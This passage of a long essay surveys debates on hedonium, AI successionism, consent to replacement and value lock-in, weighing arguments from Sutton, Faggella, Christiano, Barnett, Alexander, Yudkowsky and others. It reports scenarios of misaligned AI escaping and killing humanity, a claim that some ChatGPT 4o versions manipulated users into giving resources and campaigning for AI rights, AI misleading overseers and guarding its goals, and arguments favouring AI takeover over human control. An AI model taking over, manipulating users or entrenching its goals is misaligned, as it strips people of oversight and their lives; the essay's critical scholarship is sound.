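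However, Lila has refuted a definition of happiness that few hedonists hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as uncontroversial that pleasure and pain are mental states of beings capable of having a mind. A hedonist can say that the switch has no mind and so no pleasure. Lila agreed with a commenter that a reward system is probably necessary for sentience but not sufficient. The argument is still a serious practical warning. Engineers can measure rewards much more easily than feelings, so people who try to fill a galaxy with bliss might fill it with switches instead.

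### Value as likeness to us

Lila values experiences by their likeness to human ones, and also speculates that consciousness itself could be defined as similarity to one's own mind. This definition fits some common intuitions. Most people are certain that humans are conscious, less sure about animals the more they differ from us, and unwilling to call a corporation conscious however complex it becomes.

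Lila admitted that the definition implies some moral egotism and commits Lila to regarding a person in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American. Lila was "very reluctant" to accept this and took comfort in humans being so alike that the difference would be negligible. But most people would say that a stranger's unfamiliar way of thinking is no reason to discount their pain even slightly.

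The commenter who thought aliens would be mistaken to dismiss our experiences gave humour as an example. Lila was untroubled, and said humour merely happens to be valuable to humans. The commenter then described aliens who knew the pain of blows and cuts but not of burning or drowning, and who therefore saw no reason to save us from either. This example is much harder to dismiss, because someone who doesn't mind aliens missing our humour can still think they would be making a terrible mistake by letting us burn.

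Lila also conceded that some states might be better than ours in degree, "e.g. developing purer heroin". This helps the hedonist's case a good deal, because if a purer form of a human pleasure is better than the original, value doesn't depend only on closeness to ordinary human life.

A mind's likeness to ours is more convincing as evidence that it is conscious than as the source of its value. Human brains are the systems we can be most confident are conscious, so the more closely a new mind resembles one, the safer it is to assume that it feels something. The commenter accepted this much. Such evidence favours Pearce's happy animals and people over hedonium, but it doesn't imply that a strange mind's joy or pain would count for less if we knew it was there.

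### The best outcome or another kind of paperclip

LessWrong describes an AI that is told to maximise happiness and tiles the universe with hedonium. Some people think this would be good, while others cite it as proof that human values can't be reduced to happiness. The second group sees it as close to the paperclip case, because one substance would fill the universe and nobody would be left to remember or love anything. The two outcomes could also come about in the same way, since Bostrom observes that an AI maximising pleasure would probably kill us all because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce it.

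This makes hedonium the clearest test of whether people treat post-human futures consistently. People can agree on every fact about hedonium, including that it feels wonderful, and still disagree about whether it would be a success or a disaster, whereas people who disagree about emulations may just expect different things to happen. Someone who fears AI because it might discard friendship, art and curiosity should fear hedonium for the same reason, even if humans build it on purpose.

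A strict hedonist can consistently dread a universe of paperclips and welcome one of hedonium, but can't also object to AI because it won't share human values, since most humans don't want hedonium either. Suppose hedonium yields a million times as much pleasure per unit of energy as human lives do (an invented figure). A human utopia that used all the energy in reach would then achieve a millionth of the best outcome, so the hedonist should consider it much closer in value to the paperclips than to success. By the same reasoning, the hedonist should prefer a takeover by an AI that would create hedonium to continued human control. Few people who speak hopefully of hedonium seem to want that, which suggests that most of them also value something besides pleasure.

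### If preventing suffering matters most

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he puts preventing suffering first. He cites Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose joy depends on the torment of one child, and says he would walk away from it. If he had a switch that ended all suffering by ending all life, he would press it, although in practice he wants the law to protect life. For a pure negative utilitarian, hedonium is no better than an empty universe. Some Epicureans reach a similar conclusion from a different theory of pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* explains that they regard the complete absence of pain as the limit of pleasure, so for them nothing is better than contentment.

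People with these views worry about large futures that most others would celebrate. If 10³⁸ people lived at once and 99% of them were very happy, the other 10³⁶ would be suffering, far more people than have ever lived on Earth. Those who hold these views would rather make such suffering less likely than make a happy universe bigger.

Pearce acknowledges that the pure version has its own absurd result, since it seems to favour painlessly destroying a perfect civilisation to prevent a single pinprick. He replies that the fear of being destroyed would be worse than the pinprick, but this doesn't cover destruction without warning, and he accepts that the argument needs more work. He thinks classical utilitarians have equal trouble, because they would have to accept a genie's offer to increase one person's agony as long as another person's pleasure grew even faster. Raal said he would choose a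 world turned into hedonium over a lifeless one, and Pearce agreed.

### Sharing out the galaxies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a compromise of turning everything except the Milky Way into hedonium. People would still have a whole galaxy to live in, and because there are about a hundred billion others, the hedonist would lose only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure.

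The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that the other galaxies are irrelevant because they turn out the same either way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, and keeping it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Nobody excuses a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy, but doubts that this preference is compatible with giving morality great weight. If hedonism is true, he is right. The proposal makes more sense as a bargain between people who disagree, since a hedonist who might otherwise get nothing should be delighted with all but one galaxy.

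Others have suggested similar bargains. Pearce imagines a civilisation living on gradients of bliss, surrounded by vast expanses of hedonium. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes giving digital minds the great majority of resources and humans the rest. Both might accept this because the digital minds would produce so much more to share. A commenter told Lila that a singleton could put some resources into hedonium, art, biodiversity and even paperclips, if that made people more willing to accept it.

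The commenter added that such deals are much easier when values compete for resources than when they are opposed. An art lover loses little if a distant galaxy becomes hedonium. But someone who wants above all to prevent suffering won't be satisfied with a galaxy of their own if another owner is free to make dolorium. They would need a rule about what everyone may do with their share, and somebody strong enough to enforce it.

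Another commenter under Lila's post suggested dividing matter among several kinds of mind, in case some turn out to feel nothing. Suppose exactly one of two designs can feel pleasure, and there is a 60% chance that it is the first. Putting all matter into the first design gives an expected 60% of the possible pleasure, so a strict maximiser would do that. An even split guarantees 50%, which would suit people willing to give up some expected pleasure to avoid a 40% chance of a universe with none.

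## Are AI successors worse heirs than human descendants?

Someone who would welcome a takeover by an AI that made hedonium accepts that humans need not inherit the future. Successionists also accept this, since they think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. They are usually not hedonists, and they tend to imagine successors that explore, think and create as well as feel.

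### Who would welcome replacement

As early as 1987, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that machines would grow into "something transcending everything we know", and that we could take pride in them as our descendants. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) describes how well the technology industry received this vision. Moravec also expected human minds to move into machines, so he was predicting both uploads and AI successors. He called the machines our "mind children", and parents don't normally consider it a disaster that their children will outlive them.

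Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it), goes further. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book. Sutton asks his audience to suppose that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone, then asks whether this would be "so bad". He says that humans succeeded earlier species and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever.

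Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is known as a successionist because of an argument with Elon Musk. The New York Times reported that Page expected humans to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. These accounts of a private argument come from other people, and they don't show whether Page would object if the winning intelligences killed the rest.

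Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has tried to turn such remarks into a programme. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and wise that you would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself". He argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it.

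Sutton's appeal to history is weak, because the next replacement wouldn't be good just because species have always replaced one another. People can also object to AIs killing everybody without believing that *Homo sapiens* should last forever. Faggella's argument is better because he identifies something worth passing on, but it works only if the AI really would preserve what he values.

### How organised is the view?

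By June 2025, Faggella had gathered about 100 people in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes another symposium he held in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. The invited guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

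The guests disagreed about what should come after us. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep an improved version of humanity going. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of people would survive the transition. A researcher at a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said that AIs learn from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

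Vox says the view is becoming highly influential. Its evidence is mostly the guest list and praise from investors and executives for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. The movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But people can attend a talk without agreeing with it, and some executives may like the acceleration more than the philosophy. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports hearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but doesn't think the position is common.

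Musk has become hard to classify. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) says many people took Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace our species. But in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a report that Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, which implies that humans would survive.

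The Labradors fit a more popular view, "handoverism", in which humans survive but let AI direct the future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Teslo puts support for it in the AI safety community at 30–40%, though this is one writer's rough estimate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects handover, as do the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak. Mowshowitz thinks none of the critics has a workable alternative, apart from not building superintelligence.

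People can support a handover because they want humans to be safe and happy, so a handover isn't a form of successionism. But it would leave humans unable to stop the AI if it later decided to replace them.

### Which AIs would deserve to inherit?

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. An AI with its own aims could be unaligned in this narrow sense and still do something wonderful with the universe.

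Christiano's test for a good successor is whether we would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the successor's future has to be worth more than 0.9. This is a demanding test, and a successor that fails it could still be the better choice if the alternative were worse. For example, a successor whose future was worth 0.7 would be better than a gamble with a 40% chance of extinction, which would be worth 0.6.

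Christiano doesn't believe that every AI would be a good successor. People who feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they do, are comparing them to children, but he thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies. Optimists picture AIs spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art, but an automated PepsiCo might equally well do so in pursuit of its own strange kind of profit.

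One candidate he considers is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation. We might give it control if it would do the same for a civilisation in our position. If many civilisations followed this rule, each would sometimes give up a universe but might also receive one from a civilisation that would otherwise have gone extinct. For this to work, we would have to know how the simulated creatures would behave when they didn't suspect a test. We would also have to expect creatures with a history like ours to want things we could approve of.

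A reader objected that if we trusted such a civilisation so much, it would already be aligned, just by an unusual route. It wouldn't be aligned in Christiano's sense, because it wouldn't be trying to carry out our wishes. But the reader has a point, since we would choose this heir expecting to approve of its values. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't support building AI quickly and trusting whatever emerges.

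### Shiller's case for making way

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction if we can create artificial beings with better lives. He assumes that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He adds that we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, and that the world could be much better if we used the planet's resources for them instead of for more humans.

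Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth could support 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 6 each, or 30 billion artificial beings with 9 each. Total wellbeing would be 60 billion in the first case and 270 billion in the second. Replacing humans wouldn't require anyone to die early, because the last humans could live out their lives and have no children.

Those last humans might lose a good deal. Many people want children and grandchildren, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose interest in much of what makes their lives worthwhile. Successors who continued our science and music might lessen that loss, but probably not for someone who wanted a family.

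The argument also applies to the successors. If somebody later designs creatures with a wellbeing of 12, they should replace the ones with 9, and so on until nobody can think of an improvement. Some total utilitarians will accept this. But anyone who thinks a flourishing artificial civilisation would be entitled to continue has to explain why ours isn't entitled to do the same.

Shiller's argument relies heavily on the premise that developers could choose an AI's traits. If they could give an AI exactly the traits they wanted, they would have solved most of the alignment problem, so the argument supports replacement only by beings whose design we understand very well. It also doesn't favour machines in particular, since enhanced humans would have the better claim if their lives were better for the same resources.

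### Might an accident do as well?

Matthew Barnett asks how bad it would be, by total utilitarian standards, if researchers failed to align AI and produced AIs that nobody would have chosen. Total utilitarians want as much happiness, or as many satisfied preferences, as possible, and don't care whether humans or machines have them. Barnett concludes that the value of alignment work by this standard is very uncertain, and plausibly close to zero.

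Barnett thinks unaligned AIs could well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness has apparently evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and sophisticated AIs may process information in similar ways. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips might take conscious satisfaction in making them. He doesn't find this much less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch.

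He also expects the AIs to want things less peculiar than paperclips. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even misaligned AIs should absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. He accepts that an AI can understand these ideas without sharing our preferences.

The rest of Barnett's argument is about humans, few of whom are utilitarians. We mostly want comfort and wealth for ourselves and our families, we breed animals to eat them, and many of us would rather keep a wilderness than cover it with computers running happy minds. If either people or unaligned AIs were in control, he thinks the number of conscious AIs would depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to use than unconscious ones.

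One possible reply is that we know humans are conscious. If unaligned AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious, their civilisation would have to produce about 43% more wellbeing than ours to be worth as much in expectation. Barnett thinks this is quite possible, because AIs might be more conscious than we are, or need fewer resources to have the same experience.

His claim about economics is more doubtful. Most of the good lives in a very large future might come from people who deliberately create them, even if such people are rare. To use invented numbers, suppose humans devote 1% of their resources to creating good lives, and each unit of those resources produces a thousand times as much wellbeing as a unit in the ordinary economy. The 1% would then produce about ten times as much wellbeing as the other 99%. An AI future would contain less than a fifth as much wellbeing as ours if AIs used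 0.1% of their resources this way, and nearly twice as much if they used 2%.

To compare a human civilisation with an AI one, we would need to know how many altruists each would have and what those altruists would want. Humans who reflected for a long time might become more altruistic, and AIs trained on our moral philosophy might too. Barnett is right that total utilitarians can't assume humans would do better. But even small differences between the two civilisations could make one future several times better than the other, so it is risky to treat the two futures as roughly equal.

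Barnett thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today, whom an unaligned AI might kill and an aligned one could make much better off. But he rejects giving extra weight to the survival of the human species, which he regards as discrimination. He also thinks that if an AI killed everyone, it would not be far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades, as they already will. Many people will disagree, because we don't normally excuse a killer on the grounds that the victim would have died eventually.

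### Alexander's tests

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander says he can imagine some futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. In one, AIs like the friendly robots of science fiction live alongside people for a while, then settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. In another, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all records of human history because they contain atoms it can use. He expects something in between and suggests several questions to ask about a possible successor.

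One question is whether an AI successor would be conscious. Consciousness might come with any mind clever enough to outcompete us, or only with a small minority of useful designs. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and AIs had nothing like these when he wrote.

Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. A single model can run as millions of copies at once, but the copies might work together more like a hive mind than a nation.

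He then asks whether the successors would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics would help it make paperclips. But music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, and people may make art largely to impress one another. Training an AI ruthlessly for one goal might remove all of this.

Some successionists hope to avoid choosing between human and AI heirs by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. People don't merge with a technology just because they can: surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time people can merge their minds with AI,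 the merged minds will be less capable than AIs alone.

Even if the AIs passed every test, Alexander would still be uneasy. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with their own hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would use a clever trick to stop them if there were one. He adds that we wouldn't call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is superior, and that he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't replace us by force.

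### Cosmopolitans who expect the worst

Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings, an outlook he and Soares call cosmopolitan. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but they expect that a superintelligence built soon would kill us and then create a future that even a cosmopolitan would find horrifying.

They argue that most possible minds aren't cosmopolitan. A superintelligence with no interest in other civilisations would take the resources they needed or prevent them from ever arising. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to create other conscious minds. Someone who values variety therefore has a good reason not to give absolute power to a mind that doesn't value it.

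Soares illustrates this with a parable about engineers who reassure one another that their AI's values will be complex. The AI escapes, kills everyone, and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures act out exaggerated versions of whatever drives it picked up in training. The AI has taken itself apart to save resources, so nobody is watching. The puppets never say the same thing twice, which makes the shows complex in a technical sense. (By one standard mathematical measure, a long string of random digits is more complex than a poem of the same length.)

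The parable is relevant to Barnett's point about human writing because an AI could learn from people and still reproduce only the parts of human life that happened to match its drives, just as a puppet can have a human shape and feel nothing. Training on human data therefore doesn't guarantee a good successor, but the parable doesn't establish that the puppet theatre is likely. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their claim, which Hanson disputes, that we can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful.

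### From a good successor to the likely one

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit accuses many successionists of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone advances a strong claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged. The strong claim here is that whatever kind of succession we get if we do nothing to prevent it will be good. The weaker claim is that some kind of succession may happen one day and could even be desirable. The weaker claim is easy to defend, but it doesn't support the strong one.

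Christiano and Shiller defend only the weaker claim, that some AIs could be worthy successors. Christiano asks which AIs would deserve to inherit, and Shiller assumes that we can choose their traits. Sutton's remark goes much further, since he was talking about AIs that had refused to cooperate and killed everyone. Barnett does argue for something close to the stronger claim, but he gives reasons for it and limits his conclusion to one moral theory.

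Most of Kulveit's essay explains why successionism might spread. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. A theory that makes them heroes of cosmic history relieves the tension. This may be true of many people, but it isn't evidence that successionism is false, which Kulveit deliberately treats as a separate question. The belief that nothing could replace humans is comforting too.

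Dai feared that an AI could be good at persuading people without reasoning well, and Kulveit gives an example. Some versions of ChatGPT 4o persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, but Kulveit sees no sign that these versions had made much progress in moral philosophy. A more capable AI might convince us that it deserved to inherit the world, whether or not it did.

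### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the condition of the world afterwards. This distinction helps explain why people who agree that extinction would be terrible can disagree about successors. Nearly everyone thinks it would be bad to go extinct in a way that caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about what else matters.

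Torres (2025) sorts the main positions on human extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is bad in itself or because of what disappears with us, such as future happiness, art, unfinished science or the memory of everyone who has ever lived. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, because of human suffering or the damage we do to other species, but almost all of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view.

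Torres applies these views mainly to a superintelligence with no moral value of its own, but they can also apply to successors that flourish.

| View | AI kills everyone, then flourishes | People freely have no children, and AI flourishes | People freely have no children, and AI feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the killing | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further loss | Very bad, though the AI may preserve some or all of the later value | Bad only if the AI doesn't continue what mattered | An enormous loss |
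| Pro-extinction | The killing is very bad; the world afterwards may be better | Better than human survival, unless AI lives have the same faults | Better than human survival |

The middle column describes the most favourable outcome for successionists. Someone who holds a further-loss view because they care about total happiness might prefer it to human survival, but someone who cares about human singing, dancing and family celebrations would still regret it. The pro-extinctionist David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence always harms the one who comes to exist, would presumably also object to creating conscious AIs.

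Further-loss views also depend on the meaning of "human". Bostrom counts Earth-originating intelligent life as humanity, which would include a superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend the word "human" to descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By these definitions, an AI of the right kind could kill all eight billion of us without causing human extinction. Torres says this would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone. Two people could therefore both promise to prevent human extinction even if one wanted to save our species and the other was working to replace it.

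### Who has agreed to this?

Most people alive have not agreed to any successor. Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity plays even in a handover, which people would survive. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public, and replacement would probably be even more so. Kulveit thinks most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery.

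If 60% of people voted to let an AI kill everyone, the other 40% would still have a right to live. A peaceful end to humanity would require every population that could sustain itself to stop having children, and a majority has no obvious right to impose this on a minority. A handover to AI is more like an ordinary political decision, except that later generations might not be able to reverse it.

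We don't usually ask for everyone's consent to a new technology. If a lack of consent ruled out every large change, it would have ruled out farming. Lack of consent is a stronger objection to AI successors because the people affected could lose their lives or any chance to change course, and because a fairly small number of companies would decide.

Even sincere agreement might not be enough if an AI had talked people into it. Torres imagines a superintelligence persuading everyone that having children is wrong. If its arguments were good and it pressured no one, an equivalence theorist would not object to the result. But people would find it hard to judge whether the arguments were good if the AI were as persuasive as Kulveit fears.

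### What also counts against uploads and enhanced humans

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains, much as Lila does, that many people who reject AI successors still want posthumans to replace our biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed people. Someone who objects to the loss of *Homo sapiens* as a species should object to this too.

Alexander's tests apply to other successors too. Emulations might not be conscious if Pearce is right about digital computers, and Bostrom's outsourcers could lose consciousness even if Pearce is wrong. Shulman's superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the good of the group, would do badly on individuality. Competition could remove art and play from a society of emulations as thoroughly as ruthless training could remove them from an AI. Enhanced humans do better on all these tests, at least while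 they keep most of their inherited brains.

Using force or acting without consent counts against any successor that takes over, whether AI or human. The "egoistical upload" in Bostrom's catalogue would replace human government without people's consent, and an enhanced elite might do the same. But enhancement and uploading could begin with volunteers. A person who uploads has agreed to it, although other people haven't agreed to compete with a million copies of that person. Parents decide for an enhanced child, as they do about much else, and other families can refuse for as long as they can bear the disadvantages of refusing.

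Two objections apply much more strongly to AI than to uploads or enhanced humans. First, an AI doesn't start with a human mind, as they do, so we have to infer its values from its training and behaviour, and it may have reasons to mislead us. Second, some people alive today might survive as uploads or enhanced humans, but none of us would survive as an AI merely trained on what we wrote. Someone who wants to live has a strong reason to care about this, even though it matters little to a total utilitarian.

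Neither difference makes every AI a worse heir than every human descendant. If researchers had studied some AIs for a century, and those AIs lived peacefully alongside people and were clearly conscious and fond of music, the AIs would pass more of Alexander's tests than a society of emulations copied from a few hundred tireless workers, even though the emulations would have the stronger claim to be our family. But the AIs that companies could build in the next few years won't have been studied for that long. For now, both the children and the companies in Christiano's comparison are guesses about minds that nobody knows how to check.

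## Can values be fixed for good, and should they be?

Choosing the wrong heir would be a smaller mistake if somebody could correct it later. Societies that defended slavery went on to abolish it, and a society of AIs or emulations might also outgrow its worst values. MacAskill doubts that the chance to change values will last. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes and disputes a passage in which he compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes now but "might cool, set, and become much harder to change". If he is right, whoever holds power when values become fixed could decide what people and machines care about for millions of years.

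### Why nothing has lasted so far

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, explains why they failed in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). Rulers die and their successors have other ideas, and each new generation wants different things. No government has been able to see everything its people do, and bad weather, shortages and attacks by rival societies upset its plans. Elected governments usually want change anyway, because voters expect them to improve things.

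The death of rulers may matter less than one would expect. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before they die, and the regimes that outlast their leaders change course under the next one. Even an ageless ruler would have to govern a population that replaces itself every few decades.

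War and technology have also caused much of the past change in values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Printing helped Protestantism spread.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that all this upheaval is weak evidence about the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles into a slot. He thinks technology could remove most of the causes of past upheaval. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed account of how.

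### Copies, votes and backups

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

The institution would first need a detailed record of its values. The Bible has influenced people for thousands of years, but nobody can ask its writers about a dilemma created by a new technology. The institution could instead consult a stored mind, such as an emulation of its founder or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

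It would also have to keep the record intact. Parents can't pass on their values exactly, but computers store information as discrete symbols, so they can compare several copies and repair any that differ. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a mind, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a given year. If the majority decides, the record is lost only when at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of this is about 3 in a million (3 × 0.001² × 0.999 for exactly two failures, plus 0.001³ for all three).

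Three copies would probably still fail at some point in a million years, even if the institution repaired the damage every year. But with eleven copies, six would have to fail together, and the chance of this happening even once in a billion years is about one in two million.

These figures depend on the failures being independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them across the Earth and later across space. A shared weakness is harder to deal with. If a clever argument can corrupt one copy of a mind, it can probably corrupt the others, in which case a vote among them won't help.

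Error correction protects only the stored mind. A running mind has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its values, as it does with people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restoring the original version for each important decision. The institution could wake several fresh copies, present the facts to each in a different order, and see whether they agree. It could often reset the AIs that do its ordinary work, and have less experienced copies supervise those that needed to learn a lot. If some argument kept causing trouble, the institution could stop its AIs from hearing it. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

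Finally, the institution needs guards who never age, retire or change sides. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour (a full emulation would need far more computing power). At that price, assigning one AI guard to each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The institution also might not need to watch everyone so closely. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

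Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about storing the values and defending the institution, and less confident that an AI's goals would not change as it learned. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

### Emulations, AIs and biological people

None of these methods depends on whether the mind began as an AI or a human. Karnofsky describes much the same possibility for "digital people", who include emulations, in the final section of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). Digital people need not age or die, their virtual environments need not wear out, and whoever controlled the software could make parts of those environments permanent.

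In his example, a community of digital people forms a government, which turns authoritarian and abolishes basic rights. Its leader then reprograms the environment so that nobody can ever change who is in power. If a change of power were about to happen, the software would block it or restore an earlier state. Outsiders could still destroy or hack the computers, but after a long period of settling space, anyone who wanted to do so might be light years away.

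The same tools could protect people. A community could make it impossible for anyone to become a dictator, or for one person to hit another. Even so, Karnofsky considers lock-in a frightening possibility by default.

An emulation would serve such a regime less well than an AI designed for the job. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that human goals are partly about oneself, so two copies of the same person could conflict because each wanted its own happiness. Human values also drift more than a designed AI's would need to. But an emulation might work better as a ruler. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime could have lasted indefinitely.

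Biological people can't fix their values for good so easily. Even if medicine stopped ageing, a person would change over a thousand years, and there would be no earlier version to restore. Their children would bring in new values too. Enhancement could remove some of this protection. Parents might be able to choose their children's preferences, and adults might alter their own brains so that they could never doubt their religion or leave their political party.

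Biological rulers could also get most of the benefits of being digital by delegating to AIs. A government of ordinary humans could write down its wishes and have AIs enforce them after its members died. A society in which only the enforcers are post-human could therefore be as permanent as a society of uploads.

### The case against permanence

Hanson, who fears cultural drift, also doubts that anyone could stop it this way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it and it "consistently rots". He sees good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would sit in a separate part that nothing else could affect.

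This is less of a problem for someone who sets out to prevent change. A reader of Hanson's post observed that firms decline when their founders leave and their secrets are lost or diluted, but an institution with a backup of its founder wouldn't have that problem. Software mostly rots because people modify it or the systems around it change. An old program will keep doing the same thing if somebody maintains a machine for it.

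But a regime can't control its surroundings if it has rivals. An institution that resets its workers and bans dangerous ideas will probably learn more slowly than one that doesn't, and may eventually lose to it. Hanson therefore thinks that lock-in requires a single power to take over the world first. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce this, the one where a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he has long considered that unlikely.

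Karnofsky agrees that competition is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove, but gives three ways it might end. The first group to automate scientific research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and promise to leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first requires anything like the sudden leap that Hanson doubts. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" about the whole argument.

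Values might become permanent even if competition never ended. The hardest-working and most aggressive minds could take over most of the galaxy and stay in charge because nothing else could survive against them. Hanson treats this as a separate process, in which evolution selects the values that spread best. Nobody would have chosen those values, but they might be as hard to change as a dictator's.

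Hanson also expects any power that dominated the Earth's civilisation to meet aliens in about a billion years, so its control would not last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a civilisation that had otherwise fixed its values. But a billion years is about a hundred thousand times as long as people have been farming, so the prospect of an eventual end would be little comfort to someone who objects to living under a fixed regime.

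### Who might fix them?

A misaligned AI that took over would have an obvious motive to protect its goals from change, but it might find this hard. If training had left it with a jumble of drives, it would face its own alignment problem, because it would have to work out how to build more capable successors that shared those drives.

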